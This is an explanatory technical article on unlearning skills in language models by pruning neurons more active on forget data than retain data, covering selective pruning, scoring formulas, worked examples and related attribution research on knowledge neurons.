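# Unlearning by pruning neurons that fire more on forget data than on retain data

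## What it means to unlearn by removing neurons

Machine unlearning means trying to make a trained model forget something it has learned while keeping the rest. The target may be private records, a copyrighted book, dangerous knowledge or a whole skill. One way to do this in a language model is to find the neurons that are more active on the unwanted kind of text than on general text, and switch them off. The best-known method of this type is selective pruning, which Nicholas Pochinkov and Nandi Schoots introduced in 2023.

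Such a method needs a forget set, text that exemplifies the skill or knowledge to remove, and a retain set, text that exemplifies what the model should still do well. The aim is to lower performance on the forget set while reducing it as little as possible on the retain set, without training a new model from scratch. Retraining on cleaned-up data would remove the unwanted skill or knowledge, but *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes it as prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts.

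### Forgetting a skill and forgetting an example

Unlearning research began with the narrower problem of removing the influence of people's data from a model already trained on it, after privacy rules created demands to erase such data. In this setting, the forget set is a precisely specified part F of the training data D, and the standard of success is a model trained only on the rest. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) therefore defines unlearning as exact if the probability distribution over the models it produces equals the distribution produced by training on D without F. Approximate versions allow a small distance between the two distributions.

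This definition fits skills badly, because nobody can list the documents that taught a model to program. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that capabilities may derive from unknown records, and that a convenient forget set can leave out some of the documents that contributed. A request to remove a skill therefore needs its own target and test. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) explicitly depart from the usual meaning of unlearning and use the word for removing ability on a dataset that exemplifies a behaviour, such as toxicity, or a skill, such as coding. Their forget set for coding is a sample of code, which the model need not have trained on. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, call the same task "skill unlearning" and treat it as a variant of the original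 problem.

Whether selective pruning counts as unlearning is disputed. Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for the deletion of specified training data and use words such as suppression, editing or obfuscation for everything else. They are concerned partly because a model that refuses every question on a topic can get a perfect forgetting score, even though a model that had never seen the forget set might answer some of those questions partly right. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) makes a similar distinction between removal, which targets the influence of training data on a model's parameters, and suppression, which targets outputs. Selective pruning doesn't fit neatly into either category. It changes the parameters, unlike an output filter, but the evidence that it removes coding ability is that the model's predictions get worse, with no comparison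 to a model retrained without code.

### What a neuron is

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), represents each token by a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a token's running vector, known as the residual stream, and adds to it. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. Each layer consists of an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which works on each token separately.

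The standard feed-forward layer computes

f(z) = W_out σ(W_in z + b_in) + b_out

Here z is the incoming vector after rescaling. The matrix W_in turns it into a longer vector, typically four times as long, and b_in adds a constant to each entry. Then σ acts on each entry separately. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. W_out brings the vector back to its original length, and b_out adds another constant to each entry.

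A feed-forward neuron is one entry of the long vector in the middle. It has its own row of W_in, its own entry of b_in and its own column of W_out, which is easier to see with the layer written as a sum over neurons:

f(z) = b_out + Σ_i a_i w_out,i, where a_i = σ(w_in,i · z + b_in,i)

The number a_i is the neuron's activation, its response to this token in this context. The output vector w_out,i is the same for every input, so the neuron always contributes along the same line, and a_i determines how much. When a_i is zero, the neuron contributes nothing. Deleting a neuron makes its contribution zero for every input. Pochinkov and Schoots do this by setting the neuron's input weights, input bias and output weights to zero. The other neurons in the layer are unaffected, but every later layer receives a slightly different input.

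Many recent models use a gated version of this layer, which *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced:

f(z) = W_out (σ(W_gate z) ⊙ W_in z)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. When σ is Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, the design is called SwiGLU. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) studied twelve models from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen, Yi and Gemma families. All use SwiGLU except Gemma, which uses a near-identical variant. A gated neuron has three weight vectors (gate, input and output), while the older kind has two. Its activation can also be strongly negative, because the ungated factor W_in z can have either sign. The same neuron may add its output vector to the residual stream in one context and subtract it in another, so any measure of its activity has to account for size as well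 as sign.

Attention blocks also have neurons, in a looser sense. Each block contains several heads. A head uses a matrix W_v to compute a value vector V_j for every token j, then forms a weighted average Z_i = Σ_j A_ij V_j for each token i, where the attention weight A_ij sets how much token i takes from token j. Another matrix, W_o, maps the result back to the residual stream. An attention neuron is one coordinate of the value vector, either before the averaging (a "value" neuron) or after it (a "pre-out" neuron). Pochinkov and Schoots got almost the same results with both and mostly used pre-out neurons. They delete a pre-out neuron by removing the matching row of W_v, its bias entry and the matching column of W_o.

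### Feed-forward layers as memories

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) gave a theoretical reason to look in the middle of the feed-forward layer. It proposed that each neuron works like an entry in a lookup table. The neuron's row of W_in is a key that matches certain patterns in the text so far, and its column of W_out is a value that raises the probability of certain next tokens.

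They tested the idea on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons in each feed-forward layer. They drew ten keys at random from each layer, 160 in all, retrieved the 25 sentence openings from the training data that activated each key most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. One key responded to military text ending in "base" or "bases", another to passages about television shows. Most patterns in the lower layers involved wording, while those in the upper layers were mostly about meaning. Evidence on the values was weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the token that actually followed its key's top example in up to 3.5% of cases. That is far above the chance rate of 0.0004%, but it leaves most values unexplained, and in the lower layers the match rate was close to zero.

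The same experiments suggest that one such entry can respond to several patterns and that a layer's prediction combines small contributions from hundreds of entries, so unlearning a fact or skill is harder than finding its entry and deleting it. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per key. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of examples the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron in it.

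The memory view has held up reasonably well on newer models. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared feed-forward neurons in models including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 with the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to split a model's activity into cleaner parts. The plain neurons scored in a similar range on a standard set of interpretability tests. These scores call for some caution, because one test measured how well activations predict properties of a text, such as its sentiment, and an untrained model did nearly as well on it. Neurons from a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.876 and neurons in a model with random weights scored 0.837, so a neuron can evidently respond to a topic without storing anything about it.

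*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines a polysemantic neuron as one that responds to several unrelated things. Deleting such a neuron removes all of its functions, wanted and unwanted. Li and colleagues looked for polysemantic neurons in Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, by running it on Python exercises and school mathematics problems. They describe two neurons that responded strongly to programming keywords, operators and brackets, and also to numbers. They conclude that simply pruning neurons like these would harm the model's general ability. Two neurons are only an illustration, and their functions may not be unrelated, since code also contains numbers, but any method that deletes whole neurons faces this problem.

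### Pruning to compress and pruning to forget

Pruning, the deletion of parts of a trained network, is much older than its use for unlearning. *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025) describes the two main forms. Unstructured pruning removes single weights and leaves matrices with scattered zeros, which often need special hardware or software to run faster. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, channels or layers and leaves smaller, regular matrices. Selective pruning is structured because Pochinkov and Schoots wanted to know whether a model's abilities can be separated at the level of neurons, not because they wanted a faster model. Deleting scattered weights would answer that question less directly.

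Pruning is usually used to compress a model by removing the parts that matter least. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which describes a compressed model for Polish, scored feed-forward neurons by their mean absolute activation on sample text and kept the highest-scoring ones. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) used a related method, with a calibration set of only 1,024 samples to help decide which parts of a 12-billion-parameter model to cut.

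Pruning to forget reverses the rule of ordinary pruning by removing the neurons that matter most for one dataset. Many of the neurons most active on the forget set are also active on every other kind of text, and removing them would break the model. Selective pruning therefore uses a forget-retain score, which is a neuron's importance on the forget set divided by its importance on the retain set. Importance is some statistic of how active the neuron is. Lizzo and Heck argue that ordinary pruning differs from unlearning because it does not selectively target knowledge. Comparing the two datasets is meant to make pruning selective.

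### Selective pruning from start to finish

The method first appeared in Pochinkov and Schoots's poster *Dissecting Large Language Models*, at a workshop on socially responsible language modelling at NeurIPS 2023, a machine learning conference. The full paper followed as a preprint in March 2024. Pochinkov and Schoots argued that removing high-risk skills from a model could guard against both misuse by people and misaligned goals in the model itself. They used coding as a stand-in for such skills because it is common and powerful, has good datasets, and carries little risk in experiments. For the main test, the forget set was code from the software-hosting site GitHub, and the retain set was the Pile, a large collection of general text. About a tenth of the Pile is code, so they filtered out documents labelled as GitHub, which removed most of the code.

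They judged the results by two measures. Top-1 accuracy is the share of tokens for which the model's most probable guess is correct. Perplexity also reflects the model's confidence. It is exp(−(1/N) Σ log p), where p is the probability the model gave each of the N correct tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Code is easier to predict than prose (before pruning, Meta's OPT-1.3B model guessed about 70% of code tokens and 51% of Pile tokens correctly), so it is more useful to compare how far each score moves from its own starting point. Neither measure shows whether the model can still write a program that runs.

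The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect activations. Run the model on text from the forget set and the retain set, and keep running statistics of each neuron's activity. Pochinkov and Schoots settled on samples of 100,000 next-token predictions; larger samples made the pruning more precise but slower.
2. Score. Divide each neuron's importance on the forget set by its importance on the retain set.
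3. Rank. Put the neurons in order of score and mark the highest for deletion. In the main experiments this was 2% of the feed-forward neurons at a time.
4. Delete. Set the weights of the marked neurons to zero.
5. Re-test. Measure accuracy and perplexity on both sets, then stop or return to the first step with the pruned model.

The procedure is repeated because when one part of a model is removed, another part may take over its function, and scores from the intact model go out of date. Pochinkov and Schoots continued for 50 rounds, until no feed-forward neurons remained, to trace the full decline in performance. In practical use, one would stop earlier, for instance when accuracy on the retain set had dropped by a chosen maximum amount. None of the steps involves training, and all of their experiments ran on a single consumer graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX 4090.

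The re-test in the fifth step shows only how the model performs immediately after pruning. A harder test is whether the model relearns the removed knowledge when someone fine-tunes it, meaning trains it a little further on new text. Yoon and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little fine-tuning restored content that a model had supposedly forgotten. Pochinkov and Schoots suspected that pruning was more likely than other kinds of control to remove a behaviour rather than hide it, but they did not test relearning because of the resources retraining requires.

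## Scoring neurons by how active they are

Selective pruning ranks neurons by their activations alone, without measuring how each one changes the model's predictions. Pochinkov and Schoots observed that the activations of feed-forward neurons have a large spike around zero, as do those of most attention neurons, though the latter often also have a long tail or a second peak. They therefore treat zero as a default value that carries no information, and assume that a neuron's activation moves away from zero when its contribution is relevant to the text. If so, how often and how far the activation departs from zero on a dataset indicates how much the model uses that neuron there.

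### Four measures of importance

Let z(d) be a neuron's activation at token d, N the number of tokens in the dataset, and m the neuron's mean activation over those tokens. Pochinkov and Schoots tried four ways of turning a neuron's activations into one score.

| Importance measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Frequency | (number of tokens with z(d) > 0) / N |
| Mean absolute value | (1/N) Σ \|z(d)\| |
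| Root mean square | √((1/N) Σ z(d)²) |
| Standard deviation | √((1/N) Σ (z(d) − m)²) |

Frequency suits ReLU layers, where only positive activations contribute anything. The mean absolute value and the root mean square also account for how far activations are from zero. The argument for the standard deviation comes from information theory. A neuron can carry information about the text to later layers only if its activation varies.

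The four measures can give very different results. Suppose one neuron fires at 10 on 1% of tokens and is otherwise silent, while another stays at 0.1 on every token. Both have a mean absolute value of 0.1. By frequency, the steady neuron is a hundred times as important (1 against 0.01), but by root mean square, the rare one is ten times as important (1 against 0.1). By standard deviation, the steady neuron has no importance. Standard deviation also measures variation only within one dataset, so it can miss differences between datasets. A neuron that stayed at 3 throughout the code and at 0 throughout the prose would have a standard deviation of zero on both, even though it distinguishes them perfectly.

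In a 2023 blog post, *LLM Modularity*, Pochinkov compared the standard deviation, the mean absolute value and the mean square root of the absolute value as measures of activity in attention neurons. The last two worked about equally well and much better than the standard deviation. In the later paper, the choice of measure mattered little for the feed-forward neurons of Meta's OPT model but substantially for those of Galactica, another Meta model. The mean absolute value was the most reliable overall, so Pochinkov and Schoots used it for their main results. When they reversed the task, keeping code and forgetting general text, the mean absolute value was no longer the best measure for feed-forward neurons, and some ways of pruning attention did worse than deleting at random. They suspect that better measures exist.

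Frequency doesn't work for attention neurons, because nothing in the value calculation turns negative numbers into zero. If a neuron's activations are spread evenly around zero, about half of them are positive on both datasets, however large they are. Feed-forward neurons have a milder version of this problem when they use activation functions other than ReLU. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that Galactica uses, lets small negative values through. *LLM Modularity* found that frequency unexpectedly worked about as well with GELU as with ReLU. In the gated layers of newer models, activations can be strongly negative, and a count of positive values would ignore them.

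Averaging raw activations, signs included, can cause a problem when the selected neurons have negative averages. *UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) describes this in an image classifier with GELU neurons, where its method repeatedly shrinks the neurons with the highest average. Most neurons in the later layers had a negative average, so some of these were selected. Shrinking such a neuron moves its average up towards zero, which raises its score, and the procedure picks it again in the next round. Averaging absolute values avoids this.

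Pochinkov and Schoots also considered comparing the whole distribution of a neuron's activations on the two datasets, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P ‖ Q) = ∫ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)) dx

Here p and q are the probability densities of the activation on the two datasets. The divergence is zero when they match and grows as they differ. The researchers rejected it mainly because it doesn't show on which dataset the neuron is more active. Suppose a neuron's activations follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 on code and 2 on general text. The divergence of code from general text is about 0.32, or about 0.81 with the datasets swapped. Both numbers are positive, so a neuron can get a high score for being unusually inactive on code, and deleting it would damage the wrong ability. The divergence also takes a lot of computation and is hard to estimate for irregular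 distributions. One attention neuron in the smallest OPT model had two peaks, which no simple bell curve fits.

### The forget-retain score and the role of ε

With a measure of importance in hand, the score of a neuron n is

Score(n) = Importance(forget, n) / (Importance(retain, n) + ε)

where ε is a positive constant. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), who use the same ratio in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, add such constants to prevent division by zero. A neuron that never fires on either dataset then scores zero instead of having no defined score. But ε also affects which neurons come first, as an invented example shows. Neurons A, B and C have the following mean absolute activations on code, the forget set, and on general text, the retain set.

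| Neuron | Code | General text | Ratio, no ε | Ratio, ε = 0.01 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.50 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 | 1.8 | 0.019 |

Without ε, neuron C ranks first by a wide margin because its denominator is tiny, even though it is barely active on either kind of text. Deleting C would probably have little effect on general ability or coding, and a pruning round that removes a fixed 2% of neurons could use much of its quota on neurons like C. Adding 0.01 to the denominator multiplies C's denominator by eleven and A's by only 1.1, so A moves to the top.

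A much larger ε causes the opposite problem. When ε is much larger than the retain importance, the denominator is nearly the same for every neuron, so the ranking depends almost entirely on activity on the forget set. In the example, C ranks first when ε is below about 0.0024, A between there and 0.5, and B above 0.5. Neuron B is the worst of the three to prune for keeping general ability, because it is almost as active on general text as on code. The useful range of ε depends on the typical size of the activations, which can vary between models and layers, and Pochinkov and Schoots's definition does not specify a value.

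The denominator also depends on what is in the retain set. If a tenth of the general text were code, A's mean activation on it would be 0.15 instead of 0.10, and its ratio without ε would fall from 6 to 4. Neurons that respond equally to everything would still score 1. Code in the retain set therefore narrows the gap between the scores of specialised and general neurons, which is one reason to filter it out, as Pochinkov and Schoots partly did.

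### Ratio or difference

Subtracting one importance from the other would avoid small denominators. In the example, C then scores only 0.019, while A and B both score 0.50, even though deleting B would remove fifteen times as much activity on general text as deleting A. The difference measures how much more active a neuron is on the forget set, but not how much it does elsewhere. This is a serious weakness for selective forgetting, so the ratio with a moderate ε seems better on this example.

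Some researchers have nonetheless used differences. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, introduced a ranking that they call "probeless", because earlier rankings had relied on a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property such as tense or gender from a model's internal vectors. For each label z, such as past or present tense, they compute the vector q(z) of mean activations over all words with that label. They then add up the absolute differences over pairs of labels:

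r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|

Neurons are ranked by their entries in r, largest first. With only two labels, the ranking depends on the absolute difference between two means. Using it for forgetting would require the signed difference, because a neuron much more active on general text than on code also has a large absolute difference. The means are taken over raw activations, so a neuron that swings between −5 and +5 on code and stays near zero on prose could average zero on both and be missed. Comparing mean absolute values would reveal the difference.

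Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, used the probeless ranking to choose neurons for deletion, partly because it needs only averaging and sorting. They took small language models trained to recognise names of people, places and organisations, ranked the neurons for the concept of location, and deleted the top half. In DistilBERT, this cut the F1 score for recognising names of all kinds, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, from 0.937 to 0.034. In DistilGPT2, however, deleting a random half of the neurons lowered F1 from 0.443 to 0.219, a larger drop than deleting the top-ranked half caused. Although the test was not limited to locations, this result suggests that the neurons whose activity differs most are not always the ones a model depends on most.

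Another option is a normalised difference. Muizz and colleagues describe how specific a unit is to one class of images by

ρ = (f − k) / (f + k)

with f standing for the unit's average response to images of the class to be forgotten, and k for its average response to the images to be kept. This looks like a compromise, since ρ always lies between −1 and 1 for units that are never negative. It doesn't solve the problem of silent neurons, however. Dividing top and bottom by k gives (R − 1)/(R + 1), where R is the plain ratio, and this always rises with R. So ρ puts neurons in exactly the same order as a ratio without ε: C at 0.90, A at 0.71 and B at 0.14.

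Any score that penalises activity on the retain set makes pruning less likely to delete neurons that matter to both sets, and there may be many of these shared neurons. *SIMU* (2025), which unlearns by training selected neurons, found 1,768 neurons in OLMo-1B that were critical only to the forget set and 14,968 that were critical to both sets. Including the shared neurons improved both unlearning and performance on the retain set. This result may not carry over to pruning, because training can adjust a shared neuron while preserving some of its other functions, whereas deletion removes them all. But it suggests that much of the unwanted knowledge may lie in neurons with a low ratio of forget-set to retain-set activity.

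Liu and colleagues apply the ratio to models that take both images and text, but they replace the original four measures of importance with a sum of four quantities. These mostly compare a neuron's activity on images with text to its activity on text alone. The first is the gap between the neuron's mean absolute activations on the two kinds of input, divided by their sum. A neuron that is equally active on both gets zero for this part, however strongly it fires, so the score is no longer a simple comparison of activity on forget and retain data. *PPU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in vision-language models, includes the method in its comparison.

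### How much text the scores need

Pochinkov and Schoots chose a sample of 100,000 next-token predictions after also trying 1,000, 10,000 and 1 million. They cut each text off at 1,000 tokens to make the sample more varied. Pruning time rose in proportion to the sample size. Running totals are enough to compute the scores, so the activations themselves don't need to be stored. For RoBERTa, which fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one, the researchers recorded activations only at the randomly chosen 15% of tokens that it had to predict.

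Small samples are risky for this kind of score because they can miss neurons that fire rarely. A neuron that fires on one token in 10,000 will fire about ten times in a sample of 100,000, but has roughly a 90% chance of never firing in a sample of 1,000. If it fires once on the forget set and never on the retain set, its ratio depends almost entirely on ε. A sample of 100,000 predictions also contains fewer than 100,000 independent observations, because many of the predictions come from the same text. *LLM Modularity* estimates that such a sample covers about 100 texts, and a neuron that responds to a particular programming library or subject might fire many times in one of them and never in the rest.

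Muizz and colleagues show that a ratio can fail badly when data are scarce. They tested selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks every weight whose importance to the forget data is sufficiently high compared with its importance to the full training data. They used it to make an image classifier forget one of ten classes, then compared the edited model with one retrained without that class, adding up the gaps in accuracy on the forgotten and retained classes. The total gap rose from 0.29 percentage points with all 5,000 images of the class to 89.85 with five images, mostly because the edit wrecked the classifier. They attribute this to the use of a threshold, which sets no limit on the size of the edit, so a poor estimate of importance can push a great many weights over the threshold. Selective pruning has some protection because it deletes a fixed share of neurons in each round whatever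 the scores are, though a small sample can still make it delete the wrong ones.

### From activity to effect

A feed-forward neuron's contribution depends on its output weights as well as its activation, so a very active neuron with small output weights may change the model's answer less than a quiet neuron with large ones.

Multiplying each importance by the length of the neuron's output weights would leave the plain ratio unchanged, because those weights are the same for both datasets. It would change a difference, or a ratio with ε. In a ReLU layer, one can multiply a neuron's input weights and bias by 100 and divide its output weights by 100 without changing the model's behaviour. Rescaling neuron C this way changes its activations to 2.0 and 0.1. With ε = 0.01, its score rises from 1.8 to 18, which puts it above A. It also ranks first by difference, at 1.9. Adding ε keeps silent neurons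 from the top of the list, but it also makes the ranking depend on a scale that doesn't affect the output.

Even a plain ratio does not depend on the direction of a neuron's output vector. Two neurons that are very active on code could both get high scores, even if one makes the correct next token more likely and the other makes it less likely. If their output vectors were exactly opposite and their activations equal, deleting both would change nothing, while deleting one would leave the other's effect unopposed. In a possibly related result, *LLM Modularity* reports that accuracy sometimes jumped back up after several rounds of pruning. Pochinkov tentatively suggested that the pruning had removed neurons that suppressed the concept of coding, making it accessible again.

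Muizz and colleagues tested activity against effect more directly, again on images. In ResNet-18, whose final classifier reads the units' activations directly, they scored units by mean activation on the forgotten class and came within 0.08 points of retraining on the ten-class task. In ViT-B/16, a transformer, neurons reach the classifier only through their output weights and the residual stream. A score based on positive activations left a gap of 95.41 points from retraining there, hardly better than the unedited model's 98.11. Multiplying each activation by how strongly the neuron's output weights pushed towards the forgotten class reduced the gap to 11.49. Neither score used retain data, so the experiment doesn't test the forget-retain ratio itself, but it shows that the most active neurons in a transformer can be the wrong ones to edit. That is a good argument for scoring neurons by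 their estimated effect, which is often computed with gradients.

Antverg and Belinkov distinguish information that a model encodes from information that it uses. A neuron's activity may reveal a verb's tense even if the model doesn't rely on that neuron to produce the right tense. They tested this on a multilingual version of BERT by changing the highest-ranked of the 768 coordinates in a layer's output and checking how the predicted words changed. Their difference-based ranking was more likely than two probe-based rankings to select coordinates that the model used, but many of these also affected properties other than the intended one. In most cases, they could set about 400 coordinates to zero in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in later layers, without changing the error rate. The distinction between encoding and use also applies to selective pruning, but these numbers do not, because they describe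 coordinates of the residual stream rather than neurons inside a feed-forward layer.

*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* is an informal report on eight months of small unlearning experiments. Its main test was whether unlearning survived later fine-tuning, and deleting neurons that are active on the forget task and inactive on retain tasks failed it. Deleting single weights by importance worked much better, which the researchers attributed to finer control. The report gives no figures for either result.

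### Differences between the datasets

A neuron with a high forget-retain score responds to something more common in the forget set than in the retain set, but that may not be the skill being unlearned. For example, code differs from prose in its indentation, brackets, line breaks and vocabulary as well as in its logic, and a neuron can score highly by responding to any of these.

The most common tokens in the Pile include the full stop, the comma and "the". In the Python data, they include the hash sign, the equals sign, "import", "self" and "License", the last presumably because so many files open with a copyright notice. A neuron that fires on legal boilerplate could easily be mistaken for a coding neuron. Many common tokens are also easy to predict, which inflates accuracy, so a model could lose much of its apparent coding ability just by getting worse at predicting line breaks.

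Pochinkov and Schoots therefore added a measure called Skip50, which ignores every prediction where the correct token is one of the 50 most common in the dataset. They collected enough text to leave 100,000 predictions. They combined Skip50 with top-10 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right token is among the model's ten most likely. The pruning looked slightly more selective by this measure than by ordinary accuracy, so the damage to coding was not confined to common punctuation and keywords. The evidence is a little weaker for the earlier experiments in *LLM Modularity*, where Pochinkov switched to similar datasets after listing the most common tokens and didn't update the lists. More importantly, Skip50 changes only how the pruned model is tested, and the activations that determine the neurons' scores still come from all tokens, including the common ones.

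A more direct remedy is to use a retain set that is closer to the forget set. If the forget set is Python and the retain set is code in many languages, features that all code shares, such as brackets and indented blocks, should raise a neuron's importance on both sets and largely cancel out. The remaining difference is more specific to Python, though it still includes Python's own formatting. Pochinkov and Schoots ran this comparison and found the two abilities harder to separate than code and general text. Programming languages may share a lot of knowledge, or some of the success in separating code from general text may have come from their obvious differences in format.

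Other unlearning methods face the same ambiguity. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* gives the example of making a model less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The model could forget the fact, or what "capital" means, or that a noun often follows "is". Training a model to unlearn the sentence also made it unlearn that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly.

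Pochinkov and Schoots leave open whether pruning for coding removes knowledge of programming principles or only the ability to handle prompts in the format that code usually takes. Accuracy on code falls in both cases, so telling them apart would require testing the model on text that separates content from format, such as explanations of algorithms in ordinary prose and shopping lists laid out with brackets and indentation. A model that had lost its knowledge of programming should do worse on the explanations, and one that had lost only the ability to handle the format should do worse on the lists.

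## Scoring neurons by their effect on the answer

Attribution scores a neuron by its estimated effect on the model's answer, usually with gradients, which measure how fast an output changes as an activation or weight changes. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) used it in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* to look for the feed-forward neurons behind single facts, which they called knowledge neurons. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) uses it to find neurons that hold knowledge about social bias, and then strengthens them.

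### From a fact to a handful of neurons

Dai and colleagues worked with BERT-base, an early Google model that fills in missing words. It has 12 layers with 3,072 feed-forward neurons each. They turned a fact such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin) into a prompt with a gap, "The capital of Ireland is ___", and looked at each neuron's activation at the gap.

Let w̄ be that activation, and let P(w) be the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is w instead. The neuron's score is

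Attr = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the activation goes from zero to its actual value, and the integral collects the gradient P′ along the way. This technique, known as integrated gradients, comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). A computer can't evaluate the integral exactly for a large network, so Dai and colleagues replaced it with a sum over m = 20 evenly spaced steps:

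Attr ≈ (w̄/m) Σ P′(k·w̄/m), for k = 1 to m

In an invented example, a neuron has an activation of 6, and the probability of "Dublin" follows P(w) = 1/(1 + e^(2−w)). The calculation below uses only four steps.

| α | Activation | Probability of "Dublin" | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.378 | 0.235 |
| 0.50 | 3.0 | 0.731 | 0.197 |
| 0.75 | 4.5 | 0.924 | 0.070 |
| 1.00 | 6.0 | 0.982 | 0.018 |

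The gradients add up to 0.52, and multiplying by 6/4 gives a score of 0.78. Twenty steps give 0.85, and the exact value is 0.86, the difference between the probability at full activation (0.982) and at zero (0.119). Multiplying only the last gradient by the activation would give 0.11, because the probability has almost levelled off by then, so a neuron that the answer depends on heavily would look unimportant.

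A neuron's exact score equals the drop in probability from deleting that neuron alone, because *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* proves that when only one variable changes, its attribution equals the change in the output. Measuring this drop without gradients, by deleting each neuron in turn, takes 36,864 runs of BERT per prompt, whereas one backward pass gives the gradients for many neurons at once. Dai and colleagues needed 13.3 seconds on average for a fact with nine prompts. Scaling every neuron separately in 20 steps would have required more than 6.6 million runs in that time, so they presumably scaled many neurons together. If so, the scores add up to the joint effect of those neurons, and a single score may differ from the effect of deleting that neuron alone.

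For each prompt, Dai and colleagues then kept only the neurons that scored more than 20% of the highest score. Because some of these may respond to grammar or to particular words, the researchers compared several paraphrases of each fact and kept only neurons that passed in more than 70% of them (at least seven out of nine). For each relation, such as "capital of", they adjusted the 70% threshold in steps of five points until facts had between two and five neurons on average. The final average was 4.13. The small number of neurons that seem to express each fact is therefore partly a result of these settings.

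### Suppressing facts and erasing relations

The main tests used ParaRel, a dataset with 27,738 facts in 34 relations and about nine phrasings of each. Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. When Dai and colleagues instead selected neurons by raw activation, with the same two filters, setting them to zero lowered the probability by only 1.47%, and doubling their activations lowered it by 1.27%.

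This is evidence against scoring neurons by raw activity, but much weaker evidence against the forget-retain score. The neurons in the comparison averaged an activation of 2.472 on prompts that expressed the fact and 2.244 on random prompts, a ratio of about 1.1, so selective pruning would have ranked them low. The knowledge neurons averaged 0.485 and −0.018 on the same two sets of prompts. Attribution also had a built-in advantage, because it selects neurons by estimating the same quantity that the suppression test measures.

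Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. Dai and colleagues used this overlap to erase whole relations. They zeroed the output weights of the 20 neurons that appeared most often among a relation's facts, then measured perplexity on prompts for that relation and for the others.

| Erased relation | Its own perplexity | Change | Perplexity of other relations | Change |
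|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 | +106.6% | 120.3 → 121.6 | +1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 | +36.7% | 143.6 → 149.5 | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 | +128.2% | 120.1 → 125.3 | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58.0 → 140.0 | +141.2% | 138.0 → 151.9 | +10.1% |

The damage was clearly selective, but the percentages overstate how much knowledge disappeared. BERT's perplexity on occupations was 2,279 before the edit, so it hardly knew them. Citizenship, which it knew best, was damaged least. Its perplexity after erasure was 38.3, still far better than BERT's original perplexity on birthplaces. The controls were other fill-in prompts rather than ordinary text, so they don't show what the edit did to BERT's general ability.

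*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for similar neurons in models that generate text, using activation patterns instead of gradients. Switching off more of a relation's neurons impaired the model's recall of more of its facts. Some neurons served two relations with little in common, and switching them off hurt performance on both. Switching off one relation's neurons could also improve performance on other relations.

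### Facts or patterns of wording

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, objected that these neurons do not hold knowledge. They ran the same search on grammar, using pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "those horses" and "that horses". In BERT, they found one neuron for singular and one for plural. The plural neuron passed the filters for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and for none paired with "this" or "that". By the usual measures, grammar was about as concentrated in a few neurons as facts were, and those neurons were in the same upper layers.

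Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely, even though the search had not included them. But it also made "scattered" less likely, which tends to appear with plurals but can go with a singular noun ("scattered rioting"). Niu and colleagues took this as evidence that the neuron tracks which words occur together, rather than a rule of grammar. The effect was also small, with silencing the neurons reversing the model's choice in at most 5.2% of sentence pairs across four tests of agreement. They concluded that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" and that the rest of the network determines the final choice.

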